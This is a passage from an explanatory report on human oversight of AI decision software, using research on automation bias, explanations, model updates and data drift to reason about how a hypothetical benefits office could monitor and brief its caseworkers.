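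Participants paid more attention to explanations when they disagreed with the software, but the explanations didn't always help. Participants switched to the software's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the software was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience of AI did better with the same texts, switching 51% of the time when the software was right and 37% when it was wrong. These comparisons between small groups are only descriptive, so they may not hold up in a larger study.

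Seeing the software's predictions raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the software alone was right 73% of the time.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a simple model of why an overseer might stop checking. She can accept the software's answer with no effort, or do the work herself and be sure of getting it right. Doing the work takes effort *C*, measured as a share of what a right decision is worth to her. She therefore checks only if she thinks the software's chance of being wrong is greater than *C*. As the software gets more accurate, fewer cases pass that threshold, and she accepts more mistakes without checking.

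Dell'Acqua uses the model to argue that joint accuracy can fall as software improves. An overseer with useless software does all the work herself, and perfect software makes no errors for her to catch, so joint accuracy is lowest somewhere in between. This argument depends on his assumption that she always gets the answer right when she tries. The recruiters he studied were right only 72% of the time on their own, so if they had tried harder, they could easily have overturned more good recommendations.

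The model is more useful for showing that an explanation might help when it lowers *C*. Suppose a full review of a benefits file takes 30 minutes, and a caseworker thinks this is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. She won't review ordinary refusals under the new process, where the chance is 5%. Suppose the software then gives the income figure behind each refusal and the document it came from, so that she can check the refusal in three minutes. If her threshold falls in proportion, to 1%, she will check every refusal while the process is new. She will stop once the process has settled and the chance of a mistake is 0.5%.

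This supports the view that explanations matter most early on, but only for explanations that are quick to check. If software highlights the word "wonderful" in a hotel review, the reader knows what influenced the verdict but still has to work out whether the review is fake, so the highlighting gives her more to read and saves her no work. If software refuses an applicant because she earns £6,283 a month, the reader can confirm or reject that reason by looking at the applicant's payslip.

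A three-minute check also finds less than a full review. The caseworker will notice that the income is wrong, but perhaps not that the software ignored the applicant's disabled child, because the stated reason doesn't mention the child. An explanation that lists what the software took into account, including the number of dependants, would give her a chance of noticing the omission.

Giving overseers the underlying evidence may also make them less inclined to accept the software's output without question. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system tended to use its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the system less. This doesn't show that looking at evidence made anyone more sceptical, since sceptical people may have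 been more likely to look at it.

### Giving doctors reasons to disagree

Some of the most encouraging results come from changing which explanation people see and when. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 synthetic patients each, with advice from a simulated AI system. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the system 71%. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the system.

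Participants' trust in the system affected which mistakes they made next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then matched the explanation to how much the doctor trusted the system. The system gave reasons for its diagnosis when trust was low, and reasons the diagnosis might be wrong when trust was high. In this experiment and a similar one in which laypeople answered science questions, adjusting the explanations this way reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause before deciding also made them accept fewer wrong answers, but it didn't stop them from rejecting right ones.

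These experiments were small, with about 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group, and "up to" means that some results were weaker. The method also depended on people reporting their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but couldn't do so accurately enough.

A benefits office could still use the idea. Before a caseworker approves a refusal, the software could show her the strongest fact in the applicant's favour, such as a letter from an employer saying a payment won't be repeated. She is less likely to skim past this than past a reason that confirms the refusal. But if she sees such a fact on every file, including the 95 in 100 where the refusal is right, it may persuade her to overturn some of those too. The office would need to count both the wrong refusals she catches and the correct ones she overturns.

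### Reasons written by language models

Reasons written by language models can be unfaithful, as Mayne and colleagues found, and can make wrong answers convincing, as Fan and colleagues found.

An unfaithful reason can still help an overseer judge a single case if she can check it. Suppose software rejects a man's application because of his postcode, but the stated reason is that his income is over the limit. The caseworker checks his payslips. If his income is over the limit, the rejection is correct whatever caused it, and if it isn't, she has caught the mistake.

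But she won't learn about the postcode, so the office still needs an audit to find that fault.

### Teaching overseers what goes wrong

Overseers of a new system haven't yet learned what kinds of mistakes it makes, and they can't learn this directly from a reason attached to each output. Training them on mistakes that someone has already found and explained may be more useful.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrongful, 30 of them because the software treated a one-off payment as regular income, and 60 of the 1,000 files contain such a payment. If a caseworker reviews only those 60 files, half the refusals she sees are wrong, so she will correct more errors than she introduces as long as she is more likely to overrule a wrong refusal than a right one. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong refusal as a right one. Reviewing only the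 60 is also less work, but she will miss the other 20 wrongful refusals.

This kind of training makes sense in theory, but the evidence for it is weaker. Nourani and colleagues recommended showing people examples of a system's mistakes but didn't test the idea, and Visser and colleagues report a similar recommendation for people who trust machines too much. General experience with AI seems to help only a little. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants with AI experience followed wrong advice less often than those without it (32% versus 40%), but they also followed right advice less often (47% versus 51%).

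Dell'Acqua's experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations help overseers catch errors. His recruiters practised with the software on eight applications and learned after each one whether their decision had been right. In the instructions, recruiters using either of the two imperfect systems were also told that its mistakes involved close calls. Those with the 85% accurate system still overturned more right answers than wrong ones.

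He writes that recruiters with the 75% system learned to work with it and improved. But in the part of the experiment that counted, their advantage over recruiters without software was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, so any learning must have happened during the practice.

The warning about close calls may have failed because applications didn't show how near a candidate was to the threshold, so recruiters had to guess which cases it covered. A one-off payment, by contrast, is visible in the file. Training is more likely to work if it teaches overseers to look for something they can see before they know whether the decision is right.

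None of these experiments compared training people on explained mistakes with giving them a reason for every output, so they can't show which works better. An office could use both. The caseworker would learn from the reason for a refusal what income the software used, and her training would prompt her to ask whether all of it was regular.

The office can also measure whether she is helping. It could mix old cases whose right answers it knows into her ordinary work, some with correct recommendations and some with wrong ones, and count how many of each she overrules. If she overrules too many correct ones, it can retrain her or limit her reviews to the kinds of cases where she does better than the software. It can't withdraw her review from applicants who have a legal right to human review, so for them it has to make her reviews effective.

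## What happens to trust and oversight when the system changes

A caseworker who has learned that the system mishandles one-off payments may keep looking for them after an update has fixed that fault and introduced a different one. She cannot tell from the files that her training is out of date.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Bansal and colleagues (2019) proposed a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what people have learned about a system. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

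*C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right*

In an invented example, the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but both are right in only 70.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The score is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. The new version makes fewer mistakes overall, but ten of its mistakes are in cases where people had good reason to trust the old one.

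Suppose a caseworker handles 100 files with software that gets 20 of them wrong. She knows which 20, decides those herself, always correctly, and accepts the software's answer on the other 80, so the office gets all 100 right. An update then reduces the software's mistakes to 15, but ten of those are on files the old version got right. If she keeps working the same way, she accepts the ten new mistakes and the office gets 90 right, even though the software has improved. Once she has learned where the new version fails, she can get back to 100 by deciding only those 15 files herself.

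A caseworker who had always accepted every answer from the system would go from 80 right answers to 85. An incompatible update therefore does the most damage in offices whose overseers had learned the most about the old system.

A less accurate update could serve the skilled caseworker better at first. If another new version were right in 82 cases, including 79 of the original 80, she would get 99 right without learning anything new. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends keeping updates compatible in this way when doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. When it would reduce accuracy too much, users need an efficient explanation of how the model has changed.

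Microsoft also describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI system through many rounds. An update at round 75 contradicted what they had learned about the system, and the team's performance fell. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that such teams eventually recover as people learn how the new version behaves, but that the period before they recover could be dangerous in medicine. This is good evidence that the period after an update is risky, but it doesn't show that an explanation would shorten it.

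The compatibility score counts every case equally, so it can be the same even if all ten new mistakes concern people without a fixed address. An office should therefore also calculate it separately for each group. Calculating the score requires the right answer for each case, which a lender often doesn't have.

An office also can't assume that an update will make the software more accurate. Hatherley reports that adding training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. Even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. He calls it "update opacity" when users can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. If a doctor enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses, she can't assume that the later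 one is right.

### Whether people notice an unannounced update

Overseers might not need to be told about an update if they could detect it from the results. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested this with 252 participants, who tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, facial-recognition software retrieved possible matches, and participants decided which showed the same person. Everyone did eight searches. The researchers randomly chose a 2017 model or a more accurate 2021 model for each one, and asked participants whether the model had changed since the previous search.

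Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had, and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen displayed the number of results for both searches, so participants could easily have used it to tell the models apart. Instead, they relied on how accurate the results seemed, which also varied with the portrait.

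A caseworker has the same difficulty, because every file is different and an odd result may come from the applicant or the software. But she has longer than eight searches to learn what is normal.

People can still benefit from an update they haven't noticed. Participants found 56% of the true matches on their screens with the old model and 63% with the new one. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out matches the software never retrieved. In their benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying each model's retrieval rate by the share participants found suggests, very roughly, that the share of all true matches people found rose from 30% to 48%.

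But participants got no better at rejecting false matches. About 81% of the matches they picked were correct with either model. They accepted more of the new model's suggestions, including the wrong ones.

In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying such portraits were told that it had a new model, but not how the model differed from the old one. They could switch between the two, and over two weeks they preferred the new one for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Without an explanation of the change, they seem to have been left to guess at the differences. Some thought the old model took soldiers' caps into account, and some thought it was slower, although both models took the same time.

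### When the reasons change but the answers don't

An update can also change the reasons a system gives without changing its answers. Wang and Yin tested how people react to this. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. For each mushroom, they saw a model's verdict and the two features that had counted most towards it. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Everyone then saw the same verdicts, but the features given as reasons stayed the same for one group, partly changed for another and almost completely changed for a third.

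People whose explanations changed tended to notice, though the effect was small. The change made no reliable difference to their trust, their satisfaction or how often they followed the model.

Before the update, the model's explanations followed three simple patterns, such as "smooth cap and close gills means poisonous". After seeing these patterns repeatedly across 15 cases, only 98 of the 361 people could correctly answer a question about each one. Three sentences would have been enough to state the patterns, although fully describing the model would have taken many more.

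Among the 98 who had learned the patterns, the more someone thought the reasons had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be, and this belief went with greater trust. This is worrying because they had received no feedback on whether either version was right. They may have assumed that a bigger change meant a bigger improvement.

Wang and Yin also ran the experiment with loan applications, where people have some idea of what should matter. For some participants, the reasons given for the model's recommendations changed from the applicant's state and the month of the loan to credit score and income. For others, they changed the opposite way. People's stated trust and satisfaction changed according to whether the new reasons fitted their ideas about lending, but how often they followed the recommendations did not reliably change.

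That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the recommendations were the same for every group. But if a loan officer sees the stated reason for refusals change from low income to the month of application, her employer needs to know. An employer that monitors only how often staff follow the software wouldn't find out, so staff need a way to report reasons that look wrong.

### Showing people what an update changed

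When organisations demonstrate an update, they tend to show that it fixed the problem people complained about. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found in *Assessing Policy Updates* that this can hide the harm an update does elsewhere.

The study's 280 participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple computer game. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered them a new agent that fitted their corrections better, but warned that it might be better or worse overall. One group was told only that the agent had been updated. The other three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side before choosing between them: one group on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

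When the new agent was worse overall, people who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Seeing the corrected board did help them judge whether the agent had improved on that board. For updates that helped, they were right about it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the greatest difference.

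Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed which demonstration worked better. Assuming that an update helps is also reasonable, since 65% of updates in the notice-only group improved the agent's average score across all the boards.

The participants were playing a game and had trained the agent themselves, so they may have been unusually inclined to think it had improved. Still, the result suggests that the benefits office should brief its caseworkers by showing them files on which the two versions disagree, with the correct answer for each. Rerunning the files that caused last year's complaints would be like replaying the familiar board. The office also needs to give the totals, because one striking file could make a harmful update look good. Using the figures in the invented table, it could say that the new version corrects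 15 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones, and show three examples of each.

Pareek and colleagues (2024), cited by Solomon and colleagues, found that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a system has failed. This could help people who saw a system's mistakes early and never regained confidence in it, like some of the insect experts in Nourani and colleagues' experiment. But a notice can restore trust even if the update hasn't fixed the fault. An office that wants the renewed trust to be justified should say what it fixed and how it checked.

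### Testing whether early explanation helps later

These experiments concern what people learn during an update. Supporters of early explanation also expect a lasting effect, because someone who understood the original system should notice sooner when it starts to go wrong. But a caseworker who has memorised the old rules may take longer to accept that they have changed.

The office could find out by adapting a design from *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), which compared chatbot help in the form of instructions, answers, or both. The office would give one group of new caseworkers the software's answers for 100 practice files, and another group the same answers with the rules behind them. It would then make the software less accurate without telling anyone, and count how many of the new mistakes each group caught and how many correct answers it overturned.

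If the second group did better, the office would still need to find out why. The rules might have helped those caseworkers understand the software, or just taught them to decide a grant application without it. If it was the latter, that would be a reason to train staff in grant law, which would protect applicants from changes in any software the office bought.

### Changes that nobody makes

Drift can go unnoticed in a way that an update can't, because the software stays the same while the cases change. Hatherley calls this "dataset shift" and describes three ways it can happen in a hospital. A new records system may store the same facts in a different format. Richer people may move into the area and bring different diseases. Or a celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to come in for testing.

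The benefits office could face all of these changes. It might redesign its application form, a factory might close, or a television programme might prompt thousands of people who had never thought of applying to do so.

When the software gets worse, overseers' trust in it is unlikely to fall enough to protect applicants. Buijsman describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues told participants halfway through how often a model had been right. According to Buijsman, people who learned that it had been right 80% of the time went on to agree with it in 80% to 85% of cases, while those who learned that it had been right only 55% of the time still agreed with it in about 75%. Some of that agreement would have happened without the model, but the adjustment was small for such a large difference in accuracy, and in ordinary work nobody would have told them the model's accuracy.

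Hatherley distinguishes organisations that monitor performance continuously from those that look for problems only when users complain or an occasional audit is due. Continuous monitoring can use several signals, and the invented figures for the benefits office show how well each might work.

Random checks measure errors directly. If the office checks 20 refusals a month and the rate of wrongful refusals rises from 0.5% to 5%, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and an 87% chance within two. Even if the rate stayed at 0.5%, the office would find a wrongful refusal in about 10% of months, so a single mistake should lead to a larger sample before anyone raises the alarm. At £30 each, the 20 checks cost £600 a month.

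The office can also compare this month's applications with those it used for testing. If the share with a one-off payment has risen from 6% to 15%, it can investigate before it knows whether any decision was wrong. This comparison takes little work, even for small groups. But many changes in the applicants are harmless, and a change in the law can make old answers wrong without changing the applications.

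Overrides are harder to interpret because an increase could mean that the software is making more mistakes or that caseworkers have become more suspicious. Suppose the careful overseer from the earlier example, who overrules six in ten wrong decisions and one in thirty right ones, reviews 1,000 refusals.

| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 5 | 50 |
| Wrongful refusals she overrules | 3 | 30 |
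| Correct refusals she overrules | 33 | 32 |
| Total overrides | 36 | 62 |
| Share of overrides that are right | About 8% | About half |

Errors have risen tenfold, but overrides have less than doubled. The office can learn much more from the share of overrides that are right than from the number of overrides, so it should have a second person review a sample of them. If overrides rise and most are still wrong, the caseworker has probably become more suspicious and the software may be fine.

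Successful appeals can reveal faults that staff don't recognise, but they arrive months late and depend on applicants knowing what to appeal against. The office refuses about 833 people a month. If three in ten wrongly refused applicants spot the mistake in an explanation and appeal, the drift would raise successful appeals from about one a month to about 12. If the office had stopped explaining its decisions and only one in twenty of those applicants appealed, successful appeals would rise from almost none to about two a month, an increase that staff could easily miss.

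Explanations also keep complaints coming in, so an office that stops sending explanations loses one of its better ways of learning that it needs to start again. The earlier break-even calculation left out this drawback of tapering.

### Which changes need a new explanation

An organisation can't write to everyone about every small fix, such as a corrected typing error, so it needs to know which changes undermine what it has told people or what earlier checks established.

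| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The same word may mean something different, as with monthly and annual income | Where each fact now comes from and how to correct it |
| New threshold | People near the line get a different result for the same facts | The old and new limits, and who should reapply |
| New group of people | The earlier checks included few or none of them | That the office has little evidence about this group and will review its cases |
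| New legal rule | Software can apply the old rule perfectly and still be wrong | The new rule, when it starts and whether it affects past decisions |
| Retrained model | Mistakes may have moved to any kind of case | Which outcomes changed, and any new mistakes found in testing |

When the office runs old applications through both versions of the system, it should compare the reasons as well as the outcomes. Suppose it told a woman last year that she would qualify once her savings fell below £6,000. If the new version would refuse her because of her income instead, the outcome hasn't changed, but she is now spending her savings for nothing. Vaassen's argument that people need explanations to plan their lives gives the office a reason to correct advice that an update has made false. It can do this only if it has kept a record of that advice.

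A useful notice about a change in how savings are counted might read: "From 1 March, our software will count half of any joint account as yours. When we tested this on last year's applications, 180 refusals became grants and 120 grants became refusals. We checked 60 of these 300 results and found four mistakes, all involving accounts shared with a child. A caseworker will now check every refusal that involves such an account. If we refused you last year because of savings in a joint account, you can apply again."

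The office has the addresses of the 180 people who would now get a grant, so it should write to them individually. They have the most to gain from the notice but little reason to check the office's website.

Some systems update continuously, feeding each month's cases back into the model, so there is no particular day on which to publish a notice or start counting clean cases. Hatherley points out that copies of a system can also diverge if two hospitals each update theirs on local patients. A notice from the supplier would then describe neither copy accurately. An organisation that makes consequential decisions can avoid much of this by grouping changes into a few numbered releases a year and testing each one locally. It would have to accept slightly older software between releases and make an exception for urgent repairs.

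After drift, the office may know that something is wrong before it knows the cause. While it investigates, it can still tell caseworkers that mistakes have risen in a particular group, such as recent factory workers, and resume attaching case explanations to refusals in that group.

### What would justify explaining less

The bound of roughly 3 ÷ *n* from a run of *n* clean cases describes how reliable the process was when sampled. To reduce its checks safely, an office also needs evidence that it would notice if the process got worse.

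The office can get some of this evidence from its own first year. Suppose random checks found three separate faults that year. If overrides or appeals had already pointed to all three, the office has some reason to rely on overrides and appeals. If they had pointed to none, the office would be relying on 20 random checks a month to find faults, and it should either check more cases or keep explaining decisions.

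The office could also taper full explanations without stopping them, by sending them to a random fifth of the people it refuses. This would cost £12,000 a year instead of £60,000. If people in that fifth win appeals much more often than the others, many of the others are probably missing mistakes in their own cases. The office could use the difference to estimate how much the cutback harms applicants. Giving some people better information at random is somewhat unfair, though less so if everyone else gets the main reason in a sentence and can ask for the rest.

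Whatever the record shows, the office should keep the process explanation public, store the inputs to each decision and answer anyone who asks. It must also continue to give any explanation the law requires. It can reasonably stop sending the full letter with every refusal, but only for large groups whose own cases it has checked. It should decide in advance what would make it resume the letters, such as two wrongful refusals in a month's sample or any change listed in the table, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure to save money.

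### Notices that nobody reads

If an organisation announces every change, people may stop reading the announcements and miss an important one. Evidence on attention partly supports this objection. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, most participants overlooked an instruction hidden in an explanation. Mohanty and colleagues found that people who believed the model had changed behaved almost exactly as before, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

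A public notice can work even if hardly anyone reads it. One welfare lawyer who spots an unlawful rule can protect thousands of people who never saw the notice, as could have happened in Michigan. The notice's few readers are lawyers and charities with a professional reason to pay attention, so the office can publish every change in full on one page.

Each caseworker needs to know about the change when a relevant file arrives, and an email in March won't help much in June. The office could instead put a warning on the files themselves, such as "The software now treats joint accounts differently. Check who shares this one." If 300 of the year's 10,000 refusals involve a joint account, the warning will appear on only those 3% of files. The office should remove it once decisions on joint accounts have a good record, so that old warnings don't pile up.

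The office can then test the warning on past joint-account files. If it doesn't help caseworkers catch more of the mistakes, new joint-account files should go to a specialist until the software is fixed.
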